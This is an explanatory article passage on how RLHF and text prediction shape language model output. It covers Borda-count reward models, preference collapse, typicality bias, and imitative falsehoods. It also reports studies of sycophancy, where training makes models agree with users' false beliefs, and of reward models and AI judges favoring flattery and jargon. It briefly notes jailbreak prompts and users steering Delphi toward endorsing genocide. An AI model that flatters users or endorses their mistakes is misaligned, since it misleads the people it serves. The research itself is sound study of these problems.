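The proof starts from a value $u(a,z)$ that depends on the answer $a$ and on the hidden context $z$, such as the rater's income. A rater in context $z$ picks whichever answer has the higher value in that context. The reward model receives the choice but not $z$, so all it can learn is $p(a,b)$, the overall share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$. The Borda count of an answer is

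$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, and an answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win. The theorem is that the fitted score of $a$ is higher than that of $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count.

It assumes unlimited comparisons among a finite set of answers, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. Training then stops when no small change to a score would improve the fit. For answer $a$, that happens when

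$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$ in one comparison with each other answer. The right side is the number it would actually win on average. Predicted wins are the same increasing function of score for every answer, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score. This argument holds even if raters don't behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so it covers groups whose members want different things.

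Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of customers value an answer without aid information at 1.0 and an answer with it at 0.9. The other 20 percent, who need the money, value them at 0 and 1. The average value is $0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.80$ without the information and $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.92$ with it. Including the information is better on average, but the answer without it wins 80 percent of comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39.

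The labels show that most customers prefer the shorter answer, but not how slight that preference is. If the high-income customers had valued the aid answer at 0.1 instead of 0.9, its average would have been 0.28 and leaving the information out would have been better, yet every label would have been the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the order of average values, however many comparisons it gets.

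Average value may also be the wrong target. It assumes that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's, and it lets people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Borda count in effect replaces each person's valuation of an answer with the answer's percentile in that person's ranking of all the answers. This limits how much a fanatic can shift the score, but also how much a student who needs the grant can.

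The learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average value if hidden context only adds random noise to each answer's value, independently and with the same distribution for every answer. Careless mistakes by tired raters might come close to meeting this condition. Income does not meet it, because it changes the value of aid information far more than the value of advice about essays.

With three or more answers, the reward model can score one answer above another that most raters prefer. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank replies A, B and C in that order, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But B wins every comparison with C, so B's average win rate is 70 percent and A's is 60 percent, and the reward model scores B above A by about 0.3. Without C in the dataset, A would lead B by about 0.4. The order of two answers can thus depend on which other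 answers the developer included. Raters can also change the order by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under Borda count. If the 60 percent pretended to like B least, A would score highest. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but an organized group of users rating a public chatbot might.

Real reward models only roughly meet the theorem's assumptions, since developers don't compare all pairs equally often and a neural network has to generalize from one prompt to another. In a small simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues placed options on a line from 0 to 1. Average value rose steadily along the line, but past 0.8, half the raters valued an option at twice its position and the other half valued it at zero. The fitted scores dropped sharply at 0.8, following Borda count rather than average value.

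Their remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model output a spread of possible values for each answer instead of one number. A wide spread suggests that something unrecorded affects the ratings. They tested it on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and they did not give the reward model the criterion used for each pair. The method still detected the conflict between the two criteria. In one version, the answers themselves accounted for 89 percent of the variation in value in the helpfulness half and 77 percent in the harmlessness half, but only 53 percent in the mixture.

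The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model fitted to the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25 percent of these prompts. When the researchers scored each answer by the pessimistic end of its spread, the best version made this mistake on 13 percent. Its accuracy at predicting which answers raters found helpful was about two points lower than the ordinary model's. A developer could also use the spread to find and investigate questions like the one about the Pell Grant. But because the spread comes from the same comparisons, the developer couldn't use it to establish how much the grant information was worth to those who needed it, or which side of a disagreement was right.

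### From a lead in score to a near-monopoly

A higher score does not yet determine how often a language model gives an answer. That depends on the last step of training, which maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If training fully succeeds, the result has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

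$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels it and leaves the odds between them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose the college chatbot starts out equally likely to include or omit the aid information. The score gap of $\ln 4$ turns even odds into odds of $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1 in favor of omitting it. At $\beta = 1$ the odds are 4 to 1, so the trained chatbot omits the information 80 percent of the time, the same as the share of raters who preferred that. At $\beta = 0.5$ the odds are 16 to 1, or 94 percent. At $\beta = 0.02$, the weight OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the odds would be $4^{50}$ to 1, and the information would in effect never appear, even though the low-income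 students who preferred to include it cast a fifth of the votes.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider an even closer vote, with 51 percent of raters preferring one answer and 49 percent the other. Without any penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model that maximizes the score gives the majority's answer every time. They call this extreme "preference collapse". A penalty softens it, but at $\beta = 0.02$, a model that started out equally likely to give either answer still ends up giving the majority's about 88 percent of the time.

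The penalty also adds its own distortion by pulling the output toward whatever the reference model already tended to produce. If the college chatbot omitted aid information 90 percent of the time before this step, even at $\beta = 1$ the odds of omission become $9 \times 4 = 36$ to 1, or 97 percent, which no rater asked for. Xiao and colleagues stress that the problem remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, so collecting more labels or fitting them better would not remove it.

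Their alternative, preference matching, drops the reference model and rewards varied output directly. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

and the solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. This is the earlier solution with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that treats all answers alike. A gap of $\ln 4$ then yields 80 to 20, and a vote of 51 to 49 yields 51 to 49.

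The method produced gibberish in its pure form. Most of the strings a language model can write are meaningless, and there are so many of them that a rule giving every string some probability gives nonsense a large share of the total. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is, which is low for fluent text) rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. Xiao and colleagues then added a heavy penalty for strings that do not resemble natural language. With this fix, the gap between the model's output and the proportions implied by the reward model was smaller than after standard training, by about 41 percent for OPT-1.3B and about 29 percent for Llama-2-7B. Both models are small by current standards. The gap was also measured against the reward model itself, so a smaller gap is not evidence that the reward model represented the raters well.

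Matching proportions makes sense for questions without a single correct answer, such as which drink to suggest when opinion is split between coffee and tea. Xiao and colleagues want it only for such questions, since a chatbot shouldn't sometimes name Lyon as the capital of France because 2 percent of raters think it is. In the college example, matching proportions would help less than it seems to. Each student would read about the Pell Grant in one conversation out of five, whatever their income, though some need that information every time and others never do. A chatbot that asked about the family's finances would learn the hidden context and could give each student the right answer.

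### Why equally good answers give way to the familiar one

Preference collapse requires a difference in score, however small. A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time, although many others are just as funny. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of it to typicality bias among raters. The paper draws on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

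They model the bias by writing the score as the answer's real quality plus a bonus for being the kind of text a base model would produce:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how strongly raters favor typical text. (The full version has a further term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) Putting this score into the solution from the previous section gives

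$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)/\beta}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

because $e^{k \log \pi}$ is just $\pi^k$. Among answers of equal quality the last factor is the same, and only the power of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ distinguishes them. If the reference model told the police-report joke three times as often as some other joke, and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2 and the odds go from 3 to 1 up to 9 to 1. If $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, the exponent is 5 and the odds are 243 to 1. The raters need not think the familiar joke is funnier in any way they could defend. A slight preference for the familiar settles every tie in its favor.

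*Verbalized Sampling* tests for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 when Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the measure of typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 when GLM 4.5 Base did. Going from one standard deviation below average in relative typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness score by 17 to 19 percentage points. A wider analysis of 28,283 pairs, which adjusted for differences in correctness instead of excluding them, gave lower $\alpha$ values of 0.46 and 0.49.

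This is good evidence that raters favored predictable text, but they may have done so because it was also clearer and better organized, which would not be a mistake. The test held correctness constant but not these other qualities. In a further check, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52 to 62 percent of pairs from four datasets. Those pairs were not matched even on correctness, and AI models supplied some of the labels. A model trained on a great deal of competent writing should assign somewhat higher probability to good answers than to bad ones, so this result could also reflect the quality of the answers.

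The estimates also can't be put directly into the formula, because it uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while the HelpSteer test used the average per token. For two 100-token answers, a difference of 1 in the average is a difference of 100 in the total, so an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of only about 0.0057. At $\beta = 0.02$, the exponent is then about 1.3, rather than the 29.5 that the unconverted estimate would give. This still sharpens the output, turning odds of 3 to 1 into about 4 to 1, but it doesn't explain why a chatbot would tell the same joke five times in a row.

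Other evidence suggests that collapse has several causes and is not inevitable. The mechanism Xiao and colleagues describe works without typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and dataset, output can be either less or more varied than the human text it should match, and that training on examples can correct both problems. That result concerns imitation of examples, and the paper accepts that training on preferences has reduced variety.

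Zhang and colleagues also propose a workaround that requires no retraining. The user asks for, say, five jokes and the probability of each. In their creative-writing tests, this made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one joke at a time, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. So the trained models could still produce less typical answers, though they rarely did by default. The request for probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for many answers without probabilities, or slightly worse. The method's success is weak evidence that raters caused the loss of diversity, since asking for a list should produce variety whatever the cause.

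### When training makes a model more agreeable

A user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. It does not, so a reply can either agree with the user or be right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the condition under which optimization makes agreement with such mistakes more common. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. From the exact solution above, the change in the probability of agreement is

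$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A,\ e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the strength of optimization, which is the inverse of the penalty weight, so their $e^{\beta r}$ appears here as $e^{r/\beta}$. Sycophancy increases when agreeing answers have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones, because the covariance is then positive. If the penalty is heavy and training changes the model only a little, comparing average scores is enough.

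Suppose the reference model agrees with the user about muscle 30 percent of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction. Training raises agreement to 41 percent at $\beta = 1$ and to 76 percent at $\beta = 0.25$. If the model had agreed only 1 percent of the time to begin with, optimization would have little sycophancy to amplify, and the same gap at $\beta = 1$ would raise agreement to 1.6 percent.

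Strong optimization can reduce flattery even when agreeing answers have the higher average score, because $e^{r/\beta}$ gives great weight to rare high scores. Suppose the model agrees half the time, every agreeing answer scores 1, and corrections score 0 except for one in ten, which is excellent and scores 3. Agreeing answers then average 1 and corrections average 0.3. At $\beta = 2$, agreement rises to 55 percent, as the averages would suggest. At $\beta = 0.5$, where optimization is stronger, agreement falls to 15 percent because the excellent corrections become much more likely.

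The reward model learns its scores from raters' choices. If the Bradley–Terry model fits those choices, the gap between the mean scores of agreeing and correcting answers equals the raters' log-odds of preferring agreement, averaged over pairs with one answer of each kind. This average can favor correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each have a 60 percent chance of beating a correction, while the rest are so bad that they have only a 1 percent chance. Agreement wins 54 percent of all such comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so light optimization would reduce sycophancy.

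Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is sure to share the mistake. This would matter for products trained on feedback from their own users. They note that OpenAI attributed an unusually flattering 2025 update of GPT-4o to putting too much weight on short-term feedback.

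To test how often real reward models favor agreement, the researchers took factual questions from existing tests and added a user's doubt or mistaken guess. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user's position and 64 correcting it, then scored the answers with three public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, so the corrections scored higher on most prompts.

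The researchers next had a separate model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, choosing from more answers made the chosen one more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A version of the answer-writing model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

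The figure of 30 to 40 percent is less certain than the direction of the effect. The instruction to support the user probably also made those answers more encouraging in tone, and reward models may favor that tone whatever the content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but did not control for length or sentiment. One of the prompts they print asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, so it contains no false claim to correct. The reward models also had at most 7 billion parameters, and commercial developers often use much larger ones.

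Their correction subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest sufficient amount is

$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\ \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average over corrections. In the example with a constant gap of 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and agreement stays at 30 percent. Shapira and colleagues prove that among all models no more sycophantic than the reference model, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary training. They did not train a model this way, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

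The guarantee only prevents flattery from increasing, so a reference model that already flatters will keep doing so. The correction also requires knowing which beliefs are false, and the preference labels do not contain that information. Developers can look up whether muscle turns into fat, but it is unclear where the penalty should apply when the question has no answer to look up, such as whether someone should cut off a brother over $4,000.

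### When the reward model departs from its raters

Under these theorems' assumptions, a tilt in the scores becomes a larger tilt in the output as the penalty gets lighter, unless rare high scores on the other side reverse it. The theorems cannot give the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot, because that depends on its label data, reward model and penalty weight, which developers seldom publish, and on how close training comes to the optimum. They also can't show that the common answer was wrong, since the same sharpening that makes a chatbot repeat a joke about coffee also makes it more reliable about the capital of France.

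Most of the theorems also assume that the reward model faithfully summarizes unlimited labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) checked how faithful real models are, using four reward models and three commercial language models that researchers use as judges. They studied five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of evaluations.

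Random guessing would disagree with the human majority 50 percent of the time, but even a perfect reward model would disagree with it sometimes. If 60 percent of the population prefers one of two answers, a majority of three randomly chosen people will still favor the other one 35 percent of the time. Some of the 39.4 percent disagreement must therefore come from noise in the human votes. Noise does not explain why the errors lean one way. Answers with more of a feature got slightly fewer human votes on average (a correlation of −0.12) but clearly more wins in the reward models' scores (+0.36). For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the time.

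The researchers looked for the source in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4 percent of the time. Jargon may have appeared in answers that were better for other reasons, and a reward model that learned to reward it would also reward it in answers where it adds nothing. Lists had a larger advantage in the training data, at 65.5 percent, but the human judges also liked lists in the rewritten pairs, and the reward models' preferences conflicted with theirs in only about 15 percent of cases.

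The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, though often in different pairs. The language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for people. Shapira and colleagues see their own results as a reason to rely less on human ratings and more on explicit rules or oversight by AI models, but an AI judge that chooses flattery more often than people do would make the problem worse.

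Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had more of an unwanted feature. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, mostly because of large improvements on vagueness and jargon, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. On flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent. The reward models had already chosen flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and retraining widened the difference. People's votes show what they approve of, so a developer who wants accurate answers may have good reason to train a reward model that favors flattery less than its raters do.

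## What language models take from the frequency of human text

A base model is trained to predict what people write, whether or not it is true or good. RLHF keeps a language model close to its reference model, so habits the base model learned this way can survive training on ratings.

### How a common sentence becomes the default answer

Suppose that on the web, the words "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may" lead to a warning about arthritis 70 percent of the time and to something harmless 30 percent of the time. (Researchers have found no good evidence that the habit causes arthritis.) Let $p(y)$ be the share of cases in which the continuation $y$ follows, and $q(y)$ the probability that the model assigns to it. Training minimizes

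$$-\sum_y p(y)\,\ln q(y)$$

and the minimum is at $q = p$. A model that gives the arthritis warning a probability of 70 percent has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives the harmless continuation 95 percent is closer to the medical truth, but its loss is 2.11, because it gave only 5 percent to the words that usually came next.

The better predictor still gives the correct continuation a 30 percent probability, so what a user sees depends on how the developer turns probabilities into text. The myth appears in seven answers out of ten if the model samples in proportion to the probabilities, and every time if it always takes the most likely continuation. A custom can become a default in the same way. If a user asks for a wedding story without naming a country, the model will tend to describe the kind of wedding most common in its training text.

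Language models learn frequencies that depend on context. For example, a good predictor learns that the arthritis warning is much less likely after a page of a rheumatology textbook. Frequency in text also differs from frequency in life. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, found "murdered" far more often in a large body of text than "exhaled", because people rarely mention breathing.

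### TruthfulQA, then and now

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the model's training text makes it likely. They predicted that larger models would produce more imitative falsehoods. A larger model fits its training text better, which should reduce errors such as bad multiplication but make popular misconceptions more likely. To test this, they wrote 817 questions that some people would get wrong, on subjects from health to law.

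The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58 percent of the questions. Most of these were true only because they were noncommittal, like "No comment", and 21 percent of all its answers were both true and informative. One person with internet access, tested for comparison, scored 94 percent. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

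The researchers had removed some questions that the largest GPT-3 model reliably got right, which lowered its score. But the trend also appeared in two other model families, which they had not used to choose questions. Larger models did better on trivia questions with the same wording patterns but no misconceptions, so the wording alone probably did not cause the trend.

These results describe text predictors from 2021, and the 58 percent figure does not apply to any current assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on the test than GPT-3.5, but did much better after RLHF. Human ratings therefore seem to have helped correct errors left by text prediction. However, high scores are now weak evidence. In 2025 Alexander Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could pick the right option in the multiple-choice version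 about 80 percent of the time without using the question, and the test's creators released an improved version. The questions have also been public for years, so newer models may have trained on the answers.

### Delphi and the average moral judgment

In *Delphi* (2021), Liwei Jiang, Jena Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained a language model to reproduce common moral opinion. They used 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly by paid raters. The model, also called Delphi, took a short description and returned a short verdict. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child okay, and killing a bear to please your child wrong. People who checked its answers accepted 92.1 percent of them, compared with 52.3 percent for GPT-3 when it was given no examples.

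Delphi's team called the project descriptive, meaning that Delphi predicted how people would judge a situation. They drew on Rawls's 1951 proposal to build ethics up from people's judgments. But Rawls wanted judges who had looked carefully into the facts, and people rating one-line descriptions cannot do that.

In October 2021 the team put Delphi on a public website, where it gave answers such as "It's wrong" and "You should". Users soon got it to approve of committing genocide if doing so made everybody happy. It also said that a white man walking toward you at night was okay but that a black man doing the same was concerning. Zeerak Talat, Hagen Blix and colleagues objected in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that a system that issues moral verdicts makes normative claims whatever its designers intend, and that averaging raters' opinions does not establish what is ethical.

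The objection is strongest against the form of the output. Delphi outputs "It's rude," which is a moral claim, and its 92.1 percent score is evidence for that claim only if the raters are reliable about morality. If the output were "Most US raters would call this rude," anyone could check it by asking raters.

The team replied that Delphi was a research prototype for studying both the limits and the promise of such models, and that people should not take advice from it. They added warnings to the website and updated the system to reduce racist and sexist answers. They also argued that language models already in use make moral judgments implicitly, so researchers need to study how. Their later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describes Delphi more narrowly as predicting the moral judgments of US participants. It acknowledges the system's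 biases and limited cultural awareness, and explores combining learned judgments with explicit moral principles.

Several of the same researchers worked on *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a model that lists the values, rights and duties relevant to a situation and estimates whether each supports or opposes the act. For the brother's debt, the model might list loyalty to a sibling and the right to be repaid, and leave the user to weigh them. This answers much of the complaint about verdicts, but someone still has to decide which considerations belong on the list.

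### Text also contains criticism of what is common

People often write that something is common to complain about it. Newspapers report how many students cheat and call it a scandal, and reference works list popular misconceptions next to corrections. To predict such text well, a model needs to track both what people do and what they think of it. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases of What Is Right and Wrong to Do* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2022) found signs of this in BERT, an early language model. BERT's internal representations placed actions along a scale that roughly matched people's moral ratings, though it had not been trained on those ratings.

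Psychologists have found that people's idea of what is normal mixes what is common with what they think is ideal. In *Normality* (2017), Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe asked people for the average, ideal and normal amounts of things such as daily television. The normal amount tended to fall between the average and the ideal. So when someone writes that two hours of television a day is normal, that number may partly reflect a belief that people watch too much.

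Bear and colleagues went further in *What Comes to Mind?* (2020). They showed 1,200 participants 100 amounts of an invented activity called "flubbing", each with a health grade, and asked for the first amount that came to mind. When the highest or lowest amounts had the best grades, answers moved from the average toward them. When a middle amount had the best grade, answers stayed close to the average. The formula that fitted best was

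$$P(x) \propto C_\mu(x)\, e^{C_v(x)}$$

where $C_\mu(x)$ is how common the amount $x$ is and $C_v(x)$ is how good it is. This has the same form as the exact solution for RLHF, with frequency in place of the reference model and goodness in place of the score divided by $\beta$. In both formulas, an excellent option rarely comes up if it is rare enough to begin with.

In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) adapted this experiment for language models, using a hobby called "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's glubbing hours, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45, with a grade for each, and then asked it to pick a sample number.

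| Which hours got the best grades | Average GPT-4 reported | Mean of its samples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Low | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Near the mean | 45.0 | 45.0 |

The grades changed the samples but not the reported average, so GPT-4 had not misread the numbers. With random grades or none, the samples did not shift significantly. Asking for a sample that followed the distribution reduced the shift toward low values but did not remove it. Most other models' samples shifted in at least one condition, but not always in the expected direction. When low values had the best grades, Mixtral's samples moved slightly toward high ones. The main prompt asked for a number "to represent" glubbing hours, which a person might reasonably take as a request for a good example rather than a random draw.

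The test on real categories is much weaker. The researchers asked GPT-4 for an average, an ideal and a sample for 36 categories from the human study, and in 24 of them the sample fell on the ideal side of the average (p = 0.033). However, many samples were close to 3 whatever the question. For example, GPT-4 put average daily calories at 2,400 and the ideal at 2,000, but its mean sample was 3.7. Using the averages and ideals in the same table, a program that always answered 3 would have landed on the ideal side in 26 categories. The result is therefore not good evidence of a pull toward ideals.

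The revised 2025 paper, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, moves that test to an appendix, where the samples are still near 3. Its main text relies on 500 categories. In the 444 that gave usable answers, GPT-4's sample fell on the ideal side 304 times, far more often than chance would predict. Using more categories does not rule out the same flaw, because wherever the ideal is lower than the average, as with bullying or tax evasion, any answer that is too low counts as leaning toward the ideal.

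In this test, samples from the Llama base models fell on the ideal side in 54 to 73 percent of cases, and samples from the tuned versions did so in 61 to 78 percent. If this lean toward the ideal is real, some of it comes from text and tuning strengthens it, but Sivaprasad and colleagues say they have not established where the models' ideals come from.

GPT-4's separate answers about averages and ideals are better evidence than its samples that it can distinguish what is common from what is good. It estimated that about 33 percent of high school students drink underage and said the ideal was zero. But this ability doesn't determine whether a model will output the common answer or the good one when a prompt asks about neither. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a similar gap in that its tuned models could describe how a population's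 answers are spread, but their own answers, one at a time, did not reproduce that spread. The paper traces this failure to post-training.

### Nurses named Sarah

A model's default output can be more uniform than the world it describes. For *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026), Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote roughly 200 very short love stories about a nurse, and three other AI models judged the characters' sex and the type of couple. On average, they judged the nurse to be female in 73 percent of the stories, male in under 2 percent, and unclear in the rest. In the United States, roughly one in eight nurses is a man. The nurse in the stories was almost always called Sarah, and 99 percent of the couples were different-sex.

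The model could write about male nurses. When the story had to begin "At the altar, the nurse and his partner", the nurse was male 87 percent of the time. The share of same-sex couples was 20 percent, compared with under 1 percent when the opening read "her partner". In a few stories, the model instead introduced a man who was marrying a female nurse.

Rios-Sialer argues that text prediction amplifies the dominant patterns in training data, and that post-training homogenizes output further, suppressing some harmful patterns but also unintentionally narrowing the output. The nurse experiment can't separate these effects because it used one prompt and one tuned model, with no base model for comparison. Rios-Sialer also accepts that some homogenization is desirable, since a chatbot shouldn't reproduce the full range of human abuse. A developer could use employment statistics to measure how far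 the stories depart from the profession, but not to decide whether the right share of male nurses is one in eight, one in two, or whatever suits the reader.

Different models may also share default answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and many answers compared it to a river. Across 100 open-ended prompts, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers. But random pairs usually answer different prompts, and even original metaphors about time share a subject. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) concluded that answering the same prompt accounts for much of the measured similarity. Some similarity remained beyond what the shared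 prompt explained, and they left open whether the hivemind is real.

### When a model's defaults become training text

People publish text that models write, and later models train on it. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, worked out the consequences for n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. In each round, a model learns from a body of text and then replaces some or all of it with its own output. A word with frequency $p$ is missing from a new batch of $M$ words with probability

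$$(1-p)^M$$

A word that occurs once in every 100,000 words has about a 30 percent chance of not appearing in a batch of 120,000 words. If it doesn't appear and the batch replaces all of the old text, the word is permanently lost.

In this process, called drift, a form's expected share stays the same from round to round, so common forms have no advantage on average. But a form that disappears does not return, and rare forms are the most likely to disappear. Suppose the view that knuckle cracking is harmless starts with 30 percent of the text and the warning that it causes arthritis starts with 70 percent. If each round replaces all the text and the model treats the two as interchangeable, the harmless view has a 70 percent chance of eventually disappearing. A correct view that starts at 1 percent has a 99 percent chance of disappearing. Riis notes earlier work in which adding real data over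 time prevented this kind of collapse.

Riis compares two rules for publishing text when models can look several words ahead before choosing the next one. Under the first rule, models publish whatever they generate, so new text mirrors the existing text. The text then loses any structure too long for a short-memory model to reproduce, and looking ahead no longer helps. Under the second rule, a quality standard favors text with longer-range structure, and some of that structure survives indefinitely.

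The theorems hold exactly for n-gram models, and Riis doesn't claim that modern language models follow the same equations. Riis mentions standards of correctness, quality and novelty, but the theorems require only a standard that demands structure a short-memory model cannot produce. A proof checker meets that condition, and an editor who prefers elaborate falsehoods might too. Riis warns that in open-ended prose, filters may reinforce patterns that social or editorial preferences already favor. A filter that compared health claims with medical evidence would help preserve the claim that knuckle cracking is harmless, while one that promoted whatever readers found familiar could remove it faster than drift would.

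## Whether raters' answers record views they hold

People asked for a judgment nearly always give one, whether they are filtering text or comparing two chatbot replies. But they may have had no view before being asked, and they may answer differently tomorrow. Survey researchers encountered this problem decades before anyone trained a language model on ratings.

### Answers with no settled view behind them

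The political scientist Philip Converse analyzed a survey in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews, but their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been slowly changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have been worse predictors. Converse concluded in 1964 that a minority held firm views on this question and that the rest answered more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

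Christopher Achen, another political scientist, objected in 1975 that the questions were vague, so someone with a steady opinion could answer them differently each time. When he estimated and removed this error, the underlying opinions looked much more stable.

In other cases, the way a question is asked produces the preference. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a bet with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. A rater might likewise pick the validating reply to the brother's creditor when comparing the two replies side by side, but give the other reply a higher score when rating each alone.

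Finally, raters can hold firm views but read the question differently, as they may with the word "helpful". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, the revised version of *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, match each of these problems with a test:

| What may lie behind a label | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| No view (a non-attitude) | Repeat the same item later | The answer changes although nothing else has |
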